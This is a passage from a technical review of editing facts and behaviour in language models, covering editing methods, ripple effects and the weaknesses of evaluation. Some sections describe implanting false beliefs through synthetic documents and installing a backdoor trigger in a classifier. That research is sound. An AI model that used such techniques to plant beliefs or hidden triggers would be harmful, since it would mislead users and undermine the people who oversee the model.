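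Jung and colleagues made 743 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one at a time, and let the model write its answers freely. With GLIME, the model answered 67.0% of the edited questions and 59.8% of the rephrasings correctly, compared with 53.8% and 45.1% with AlphaEdit. On unrelated questions, it scored 13.3% with GLIME and 18.7% with AlphaEdit. On a second collection of facts, GLIME was ahead on all three measures, with 83.0% on edited questions, 80.0% on rephrasings and 37.9% on unrelated questions.

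The usual scoring method gives the model the earlier words of the right answer as it predicts each next word, which raises GLIME's score from 67.0% to 91.5%. Even with this help, WISE scored 37.9% on the edited zsRE questions, about half the score its own paper reported after 1,000 edits to an older model. Comparing figures from different papers is therefore a poor way to rank editors.

### Half a million real changes

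Most of these experiments use artificial facts or a few thousand questions. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. It draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as "Norway, capital, Oslo". They compared successive copies of the database from February to July 2024 and collected the triples that were new or changed. After filtering out ambiguous and badly formed entries, they used language models to turn the rest into questions, which gave 506,035 question–answer pairs in eight batches.

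Each batch also has test questions that the editor does not train on:

- Rephrasings, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.
- Locality questions, about similar facts that did not change.
- Two-step questions that join two changed facts. If a podcast is named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the model should be able to name the manufacturer of the thing podcasts are named after.

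The stream of Wikidata changes includes both news and obscure older facts that volunteers add, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's teacher. The five models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, did worse on both recent and rare facts.

On Llama 2 7B, three specialised editors (ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT) collapsed within the first few hundred edits. Another, WISE, avoided collapse, but its accuracy on the edits fell back to the level of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

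Thede and colleagues compared them with two general-purpose methods. The first, retrieval, stores every question and answer outside the model, finds the two stored questions most similar to a new one, and puts them and their answers before the new question. The second, continued fine-tuning, used LoRA, which trains a small added component instead of all the weights. In another version of the second method, the researchers merged the result into the model after each batch, with a weight of one quarter. The table averages the five models' percentage accuracy on each batch, measured just after they had learned it.

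| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Character voices | Two-step questions | Locality questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45 | 43 | 38 | 40 | 45 |
| Retrieval | 97 | 84 | 73 | 49 | 54 |
| LoRA | 53 | 47 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| LoRA with merging | 63 | 58 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Retrieval's 97% on the edited questions is unsurprising, because the store contains the answers and the method works like a lookup table. Its 84% on rephrasings is more impressive, though this score fell for older batches as the store filled with similar entries. Retrieval also roughly doubled the time per answer. The system found both necessary facts for only about 10% of two-step questions, which were difficult because they don't name the subject of the linking fact.

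Plain LoRA worked well for about the first 100,000 edits, but then its accuracy declined, eventually to or below that of the unedited model. With merging, the model learned more slowly but forgot very little, and training on later batches sometimes improved its answers on earlier ones.

The locality column measures whether answers are right, not whether they stayed the same. A rise from 45% to 56% means the update changed many answers it should have left alone, even if most of the changes were improvements. This version of retrieval also has no gate, so it puts two stored facts in front of every question, even when the facts are irrelevant.

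Editing methods have improved since then. Ma and colleagues ran StableEdit on 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, and Mistral 7B answered 74.5% of edited questions and 67.8% of rephrasings correctly. In the earlier study, Mistral scored 61.8% on edited questions and 57.2% on rephrasings when LoRA was combined with merging, and 99.3% and 85.9% with retrieval. The comparison is imperfect because the unedited Mistral scored 39.1% in one study and 48.8% in the other. Still, weight editing no longer collapses on this stream, and it now appears to be more accurate than fine-tuning with merging. Retrieval is still much more accurate than either, but it answers more slowly.

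### Patching first and training later

An owner can combine methods by patching errors as they appear and periodically consolidating the patches through fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues recommend for Transformer-Patcher. Each patch is needed only until the next round of fine-tuning, so the number of active detectors stays small. At the earlier error rate of one input in 100,000 per detector, an owner who tolerates false activations on 1% of inputs could collect about 1,000 patches before consolidating.

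LoRA with merging is the closest thing to consolidation in the WikiBigEdit study, although it trained on the new facts directly and involved no temporary patches. Its merging rule can be written as

new weights = ¾ × old weights + ¼ × trained weights.

This is the same as training on a batch and then keeping only a quarter of the resulting change, which is why the merged model learned slowly at first and no single batch did much harm. Keeping half of the change instead made the model learn faster at first, but its performance then declined over time. Consolidation can therefore work over hundreds of thousands of facts, but at 63% accuracy on the newest batch, it would lose many corrections that a patch had been handling.

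An owner should therefore test each correction on the retrained model before deleting its patch, and keep the patch if the test fails. But retraining changes the model's feature vectors, so a detector built from the old vectors may miss its intended input or fire on others. The owner would have to rebuild the remaining detectors from the stored questions. A retrieval store or a SERAC memory avoids this problem because neither relies on the corrected model's internal features.

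## Does a correction carry over to the cases it should cover?

If an owner edits a language model to change Lena's city from Paris to Rome because she has moved, the model may then answer "Rome" however the question about her city is worded. But the move also changes her country and the language her neighbours speak, and the edit may not update those answers. Researchers call such knock-on changes ripple effects. Corrections to behaviour raise the same problem, because an owner who stops a model from lying in one situation usually wants it to stop lying in others.

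### Tests of what follows from an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test built from 4,000 edits to facts in Wikidata. One edit gives the singer Prince a new brother. The edited model should then name Prince as the brother's sibling and give the occupation of Prince's new sibling. It should include the brother when asked for the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records" (who is Prince) or of "Prince Roger Nelson" (his full name). It should still name Prince's sister and mother correctly.

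The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the original model could answer. The weight-rewriting editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38% to 66% accuracy over the six kinds of question, depending on the model. Questions using alternative names raised these averages, because accuracy on them never fell below 86.8%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored about 38% on each kind of two-step question and 27% on logical consequences. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better and changed no weights. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this method beat ROME by 29 percentage points.

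In 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. In most cases, then, the edit had disturbed the related fact without updating it.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used questions that chain two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Before any edits, GPT-J recalled every fact in the original chains but answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, so 40.5% is a fairer standard for an editor than 100%. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. With MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% and answered 7.0%. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score on the chained questions to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score under the same conditions.

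Zhong and colleagues proposed keeping the edits outside the model instead. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into steps, give a tentative answer to each, and check that answer against a store of edited facts. It far outperformed the methods that edit the model's weights.

### A fact the model can state but not use

A two-step question can need the edited fact in either step, and different editors fail at different steps.

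To answer "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", a model must first identify the founder as Prince and then recall his siblings, which is the edited fact. ROME and AlphaEdit tie a new fact to the subject's name, but "Prince" never appears in the prompt. By the time the model has worked out the name, the signal may already have passed the edited layers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that AlphaEdit models answered only 2% to 12% of such questions correctly. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes making redundant edits, which raised ROME's accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points but made the edits less specific.

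Fine-tuning does well on these questions because it trained the model to produce exactly that answer. It often fails when the edited fact is the first step, as in "Who is the head of state of the country Lena is a citizen of?" Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, using a fresh copy for each edit. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and the original models already knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. But the fine-tuned models answered 30% of the two-step questions correctly. Before the edits, the same models answered 51% to 54% of the matching questions about their original facts.

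Shi traced the failure to the model's internal vector for the intermediate answer, in this case Lena's country. The model forms this vector at the words that describe the country, and its middle and later layers use it to look up the head of state. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi compared the vector at layer 24 with the vectors for the old and new answers. It was closer to the new answer in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. Shi then replaced this vector with the one that the original model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the editing method. The lookup therefore still worked when it was given the new country. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output the new country's name but had mostly left the old country in the vector used for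 the lookup.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains that vector directly by minimising

L = L_text + 3(L_read + L_keep), where L_read = ‖**h** − **e**‖² / ‖**e**‖².

L_text is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The vector **h** is what the edited model computes for a description such as "Lena's country of citizenship", and **e** is what the original model computes for the new country's name. L_keep penalises changes in what the model computes for the same descriptions of three other people. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The CaKE method adds practice questions, written by another language model, to the fine-tuning data.

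| Method | Two-step questions answered | Similar facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with original facts | 54 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

The practice questions made no difference. LEGIBLE did better than the model had done with facts it had learned in training, but it still changed a third of the similar facts, such as other people's citizenships. AlphaEdit left at least 93% of them unchanged and got about half of these two-step questions right, but almost none when the edited fact was needed for the second step.

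These tests covered one edit at a time. In another test, Shi taught Llama 3 8B twenty facts about fictional people at once. The model then answered 49% of the two-step questions with LEGIBLE and 17% with fine-tuning, compared with 67% when the question named the intermediate answer. Shi's tests didn't let the models write out intermediate steps. Writing down Lena's new country first would split a two-step question into two easier ones, so the gap may be smaller in models that reason at length before answering.

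Other methods change more than the single fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits linked facts together. On 200 MQuAKE cases, its average score was 9.4% higher than the best competing method's. However, the score only measures whether the new answer became more probable than the old one. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also edits the parts of the model that pass information from one step to the next. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5% on single facts and 12.5% on chained questions, a gap of 49 points, which the new method narrowed to about 25.

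### The new answer in the wrong place

An edited model can also give the edit's new answer to questions where it is wrong. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, edited models to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, among other false statements. When they asked which college the founder of Microsoft had attended, an edited model answered "Steve Jobs". On chained questions like this one, the unedited GPT-J gave the misplaced answer an average probability of 0.27%. ROME raised it to 41.03% and MEMIT to 25.80%. ROME also raised the probability of the right answer, from 5.2% to 18.0%, but the misplaced answer was usually more probable than the right one.

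The next table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited answer. Zhang and colleagues propose LTI as a remedy.

| Question after the Microsoft edit | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which college did Microsoft's founder attend? | 94.2 | 34.9 | 69.8 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 80.4 | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| Who founded Amazon? | 84.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

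Because ROME's key represents the subject, any question that mentions Microsoft retrieves the new value, even if it concerns a different fact. A question about Amazon has a different key and is mostly unaffected. CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, so they don't detect most of the damage to other facts about Microsoft.

LTI trains the edited model's internal vectors to resemble those of an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. This removed much of the overfitting on chained questions, and ROME with LTI still handled 96% of rephrasings. But on other questions about Microsoft, the model still preferred "Steve Jobs" about 70% of the time.

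Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used an even simpler check. They edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It still wrote "English". They tested nine editing methods on two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. After AlphaEdit was used to edit CounterFact statements into Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. When the edits instead stated a negation, such as that the language was *not* English, 83.0% of them led the model to give the rejected answer to the ordinary prompt.

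Liu and colleagues conclude that editors link the subject directly to the new word, regardless of the words between them. Their claim that every method collapsed on every dataset is too strong. On one dataset, all nine editors gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts on Llama, though the edits there also worked less often on ordinary prompts. An unfinished sentence ending in "is not" is also a strange test, because nearly any answer but one would be correct. An unedited model might also give the most strongly associated word.

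In their second test, which is harder to dismiss, they asked the edited model whether the whole statement, including the new answer, was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits but answered "true" for only 37.3% of the edited statements. The correct response was always "true", so the model usually rejected statements that it would complete with the new answer.

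### Whether the model accepts the correction

A related test makes the model choose between its old answer and the new one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three editors and asked multiple-choice questions about them. They call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. They then edited each fact to a third, false answer, and finally back to the first new answer. The columns give the percentage of answers that matched the most recent edit.

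| Editor | Writes new answer | Chooses new answer | Chooses it after second edit | Chooses it after editing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit wrote the new answers far more often than the unedited model did, but chose them only slightly more often. General damage to the edited models may explain some of this gap, since they also chose "uncertain" more often when it was an option. AlphaEdit passed the test, but it had the largest effect on unrelated answers and caused a growing loss on general benchmarks.

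A passage in the prompt could easily override even AlphaEdit's corrections. When Gu and colleagues added one supporting the old answer, the share of new answers chosen fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. The share fell less in the unedited model, from 33.7% to 14.0%. A system that puts retrieved documents into its prompts could therefore return to the old answer whenever it retrieves an outdated document.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They checked whether it uses the fact in related tasks, whether it still asserts the fact under pressure, and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead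 of the usual 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

They compared three methods:

- A persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 for each fact.
- AlphaEdit, applied to a list of single-sentence claims.
- Synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

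The prompt made the model use the false fact in related tasks, but the model often stopped using it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Document training did well on all three measures for most facts. The false fact persisted after the model was warned that its training had included something false, and through a four-turn debate with another model. Facts that contradict basic science were less robust. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but flagged it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

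The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method takes a short subject and a short answer as input. Slocum and colleagues were implanting stories several paragraphs long, so they had to cut them into sentences that AlphaEdit could use. Adding more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help. Their results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a complicated story, but they are weaker evidence about correcting a simple fact such as someone's city of residence. Owners also usually want to implant true facts, which should be easier to implant than false ones because they fit the rest of the model's knowledge.

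An appendix to *Believe It or Not* helps explain why document training works. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact elsewhere. Paraphrases of the story alone were enough to make the model repeat it. This fits Shi's finding that a model can learn to state a fact without learning to use it. CaKE's practice questions didn't help in Shi's tests, but there were far fewer than 40,000 of them, and the belief tests also let the model reason in writing.

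Generating the texts for document training took about 20 million tokens and $80 per fact. At that price, texts for the half-million changes in WikiBigEdit would cost about $40 million, although plausible facts needed far fewer distinct documents. The trained model also brought up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. After training on a false story about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, one model mentioned the drug when asked how regulators usually assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Adding ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special tag reduced these misplaced mentions but did not eliminate them.

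### Editing a tendency

A tendency such as rudeness or dishonesty has no single subject or right answer, so it is not obvious what a fact editor should change. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) therefore writes a moral situation as a question and the desired conduct as its answer. An editor can then change either what the model does in that situation or how it judges the conduct. The same procedure can make a model more helpful or more harmful.

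Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, found the layer where a model's internal vectors differed most between a safe and an unsafe reply to the same harmful request, then briefly tuned that layer on a single example. They reported that the safer behaviour carried over to other harmful requests and to other ways of disguising them.

A more recent method needs no gradient descent. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to stop obeying instructions to lie. They ran each model on 25 general-knowledge questions, once with a request for a false answer and once with a request for a true one, and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. In the standard setting, they ranked a weight w by

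|w| × (a_false − 2.7 a_true),

where a_false and a_true are the activity of the weight's input under the two requests. A weight therefore gets a positive score only if its input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is asked for a false answer. They took the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and multiplied them all by the same number, which shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is close to 300 million weights.

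An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly. On one collection of instructions to lie, the edit raised honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%, averaged over five models. Telling the models to be honest gave 77.4%, and steering, which adds a fixed vector to one layer while the model runs, gave 78.7%. A separate edit against instructions to be sexist reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Adding a prompt that asked for fairness reduced them to 11.9%.

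The honesty edit carried over well to new wordings. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built edits from one prompt format and tested them on other single-turn formats. Averaged over four models, the edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the unedited models and 83.4% for steering. In conversations with several turns, the edit made two of the models considerably more honest but the other two slightly less honest.

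But the edit did not make the models honest in general. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because the situation gives it an incentive. It also made four of the models 8 to 29 percentage points less willing to produce false statements for legitimate reasons, such as fiction. On Llama, the edit against sexism also made the model more likely to resist instructions to lie, although the researchers had not used such instructions to build it. They infer that they had removed part of a general mechanism for following instructions of this kind.

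Researchers who train models have met the same difficulty. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce older Claude models' misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model on a rather different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. These results come from training, so they don't show what a local correction would do, but they suggest caution about any behavioural edit built from examples that closely resemble its test. Like the experiments with synthetic documents, they also suggest that it helps to present the lesson in many different ways, which an edit made from one prompt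 or 25 questions does very little.

### The case for keeping corrections narrow

Sutton and colleagues aim each edit at a single prompt because broader edits risk breaking correct answers. In the experiments above, for example, LEGIBLE changed a third of similar facts, document training made models mention a drug unprompted, and the honesty edit interfered with fiction. A model's owner can test a correction to one prompt almost completely, but nobody can list in advance everything a broad change will affect.

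A narrow gated edit is also easier to undo because the owner can delete it. Reversing a weight-rewriting edit with another edit is less reliable. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, AlphaEdit models chose the new answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the researchers had changed the facts and changed them back. The owner can instead restore a saved copy of the weights, but that also discards every correction made since.

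A narrow correction leaves the model inconsistent. It may output that Lena lives in Rome and, a moment later, that she lives in France. Someone who asks only about the country gets an outdated answer with no sign that anything is wrong. The owner could correct each consequence separately, but there are many. RippleEdits has roughly 15 to 21 questions per edit whose answers should reflect the change, and it covers only facts within two steps of the edit. For 10,000 corrected facts, that could mean about 200,000 extra detectors. If each fired wrongly on one input in 100,000, as in the earlier example, and their errors were independent, about 86% of inputs would wrongly trigger at least one.

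A MeLLo-style external store avoids much of this conflict. It needs only one entry per fact, which the owner can inspect and delete, and the model works out the consequences when someone asks about them. But each question takes several steps to answer, and the method depends on the model splitting the question correctly and finding the right entry.

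## What tests would show that a correction works in deployment?

Users phrase questions in their own words and read whatever the model writes. Most published scores for language-model edits come from easier tests, which check whether the model gives one prepared answer a higher probability than another or can finish an answer the tester has partly supplied.

### How zsRE and CounterFact score an edit

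For each edit, both collections provide the edited prompt, at least one rephrasing of it and at least one prompt whose answer should not change. The scores on these three kinds of prompt are often called efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and they correspond roughly to reliability, generality and locality.

On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if it only makes the new answer more probable than the old one. An edit that gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1% would succeed, although the model will almost always write something else.

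On zsRE, a correction is meant to make the wanted answer the model's most probable one. Most answers have several tokens, and researchers usually score them by teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier tokens of the right answer before each prediction. The score is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Suppose the right answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the model would have answered "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". It gets the first word wrong, but the tester then supplies "Illinois" and the model correctly predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". The model scores 75%, even though its own answer would have named the wrong university.

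Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested whether this score is higher for facts a model can recall. They asked an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and had another language model judge whether Llama's freely written answers agreed with those in the collection. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% where the two answers agreed and 37.6% where they did not, so it barely distinguished facts the model could recall from facts it could not.

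zsRE is also a weak test of side effects, because its unrelated questions have so little in common with the edited ones. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, the zsRE locality score fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, while the CounterFact score for neighbours fell by almost half.

### When the model writes its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much the usual scoring overstates the success of editing methods. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering datasets, which include real Google searches and trivia. For single edits to Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 96.8% success under the usual scoring and 38.5% under realistic conditions.

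To find the causes, they made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and changed the test one element at a time. The table shows their results, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
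| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Adding the instruction "Please answer the question:" and putting "Q:" and "A:" around the question was enough to stop most of GRACE's corrections from working, presumably because it moved the feature vectors outside the stored radius.

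Teacher forcing gives the model the earlier words of the answer and stops it where the answer ends. Removing both kinds of help accounts for about 39 of the 63 points lost between the first row and the last. When the edited models chose where to stop, they often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by adding more text. One model had learned "April 1st" as the answer to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating the name of the first Nobel laureate in physics.

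The judge's instructions, printed in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, count a correct answer as wrong if the model repeats it. Repetition is annoying but does not misinform anyone, and a program could cut the text after the first line. The 38.5% therefore measures how often an edited model gives a correct answer without repeating it, and some of the failures contain the corrected fact. Unedited models can also keep generating text after answering, so a fair test would compare answers about edited facts with answers about facts the model could already state correctly.

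Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in sequence, using questions that none of the three unedited models had answered correctly. Under realistic conditions, FT-M did best, with 53% of edits working on Llama 2 7B, 45% on Mistral 7B and 23% on Llama 3 8B. The usual scoring gave it at least 92% on all three. But FT-M also badly damaged the models, which then scored only 7%, 20% and 0.4% respectively on unrelated questions. GRACE kept every unrelated answer, but only about 2% of its edits worked. The average reliability of all methods except FT-M was about 3%. Yang and colleagues give this average as 9.3%, but their detailed results show that their figure includes FT-M.

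Editing in batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best making all 1,000 edits at once and FT-M did best making them one at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size.

These results cover only six methods, most of them not designed for long sequences. Newer editors do better, but researchers have not agreed on a realistic test. *EtCon* (2025) follows the stricter procedure, in which the model writes until it stops on its own and a second model judges the answer. Jung and colleagues let models write freely when they tested GLIME. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also scores generated text but cuts it to the length of the longer of the old and new answers, so its test would not detect a model that keeps writing past that point. Ma and colleagues kept the standard metrics to compare StableEdit with earlier editors, so its score of about 90%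 after 20,000 edits is not comparable with results from free generation.

### Measuring what changed elsewhere

The natural test of locality is to compare the model's answers before and after the edit, but the standard tests compare the edited model's answers with a fixed list of correct ones. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's own answers matched the listed ones on only about 33% of zsRE's locality questions and 51% of CounterFact's. If an edit replaces one wrong answer with another, these tests usually don't detect the change.

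They propose comparing the model's most probable first tokens before and after the edit. If A and B are the two sets of *k* tokens, the overlap is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k.

If four of the five most probable tokens stay the same, the overlap is 80%. With *k* = 1, the measure is the share of questions whose most probable first token has not changed.

To compare this measure with the standard ones, they varied λ, which sets how strongly MEMIT protects old associations. After 2,000 edits in one batch, reducing λ from 1.5 million to 150 lowered the standard CounterFact score only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of questions with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On zsRE, weakening the protection raised the standard score from 39.4% to 42.9% but lowered the share with an unchanged top token from 82.6% to 29.4%.

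They found similar disagreements when comparing editors. These are percentages for zsRE's unrelated questions after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, again made in one batch.

| Editor | Standard locality score | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| RLEdit | 36.7 | 1.7 |

RLEdit changed the top token for more than 98% of unrelated questions, but the model's standard score hardly changed. With AlphaEdit, the standard score improved. RLEdit's designers trained it for sequences of edits, so testing it on one large batch may be unfair. Rankings of ten editors by the standard scores were also almost unrelated between the two collections, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the new measures.

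An edit can change the tokens in a model's response without changing the answer. Before editing, Llama 3 almost never began its response with the exact answer in zsRE, but it did so for 5% of unrelated questions after MEMIT edits and 7% after AlphaEdit edits. The edits probably made its answers shorter, and a change from "The capital is Paris" to "Paris" does no harm. The overlap reveals changes that the standard scores miss, but someone still has to read the full answers to see which ones matter.

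### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, showed the same problem in classifiers. They trained a model with 110 million weights to label film reviews as positive or negative, then tuned it to label a negative review positive whenever it contained the rare word "cf". This is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker might install, but like a local correction, it is meant to change the output only on chosen inputs.

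Ordinary tuning lowered accuracy on normal reviews only slightly, from 93.59% to 93.26%. Zhang and colleagues calculated a consistency score C, the correlation between the model's scores on individual reviews before and after tuning. C would be 1 if the tuning had changed nothing, but it was 0.697.

If each review scores 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, C reveals how many labels changed. With accuracies *a* before and *a′* after, the share is

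a + a′ − 2(aa′ + C√(a(1 − a)a′(1 − a′))).

This gives about 3.7% of labels changed, eleven times the drop in accuracy. About 2.0% of reviews went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, so their effects on average accuracy almost cancelled out. A more selective method, which changed only 1,000 weights, installed the backdoor just as well and had a consistency of 0.941. By the same formula, it changed about 0.7% of labels.

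Tuning only a few weights was not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues tuned 100,000 randomly chosen weights, accuracy on normal reviews fell to 65.68% and the backdoor worked only about half the time.

In a dialogue system, the average score showed even less about how individual replies changed. Teaching the system to answer "May the force be with you" with "And also with you" lowered its average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, only from 0.165 to 0.160. But the correlation between individual replies' scores before and after was only 0.157.

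### How many test prompts are enough?

Suppose an owner tries a correction on 1,000 unrelated prompts and sees no false activation. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

If a correction activates falsely on none of 1,000 test prompts, its false activation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million queries. For *n* prompts without a false activation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 prompts without a false activation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single false activation in 1,000 prompts raises the limit to about 4,700 per million.

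The prompts also have to be independent. A thousand prompts from 50 conversations provide less evidence than a thousand from separate users, because prompts in the same conversation resemble each other. Testing 100 edits with ten rephrasings each does not give 1,000 independent tests of an editor, because an edit that fails on one wording will probably fail on others.

A random sample may contain none of the cases most at risk. If one query in 1,000 closely resembles a corrected one, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no such query. The owner therefore needs a separate test set of these near misses, and should report its results separately, because failures would be hard to see in an average over thousands of easy prompts.

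### Choosing the cases

A test plan should start with errors the model made in service, not with invented statements like CounterFact's. Published experiments also tend to use older models. Liu and colleagues explain that newer models may have been trained on the test collections. Results on GPT-2 XL or Llama 3 8B are a reason to try a method on a current model, but not evidence that it will work there.

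The owner should set some errors aside for testing before building the corrections. Most tests of the pedestrian filters lacked this step. For example, the owner could build corrections from June's errors and test them on July's. All frames from one scene, or all messages from one user, should go on the same side of the split. For language models, the held-out cases should include rephrasings written by people and questions that reverse the fact. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME requires separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

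Single-prompt correctors, such as the detectors of Sutton and colleagues, should show some advantage over an exact lookup table, for example by recognising the prompt when a user adds a comma. It would be unfair to reject them for missing related errors.

The near misses should include other facts about the same subject, the same fact about similar subjects, and negated versions of the corrected statement. The corrected model should respond to each as the original model did, unless the correction logically changes the answer. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes CounterFact's near misses harder by putting the edited fact before each one. For example, after an edit to the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". This resembles a real conversation in which a user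 asks about the corrected fact and then about a related one.

### Comparing answers on live traffic

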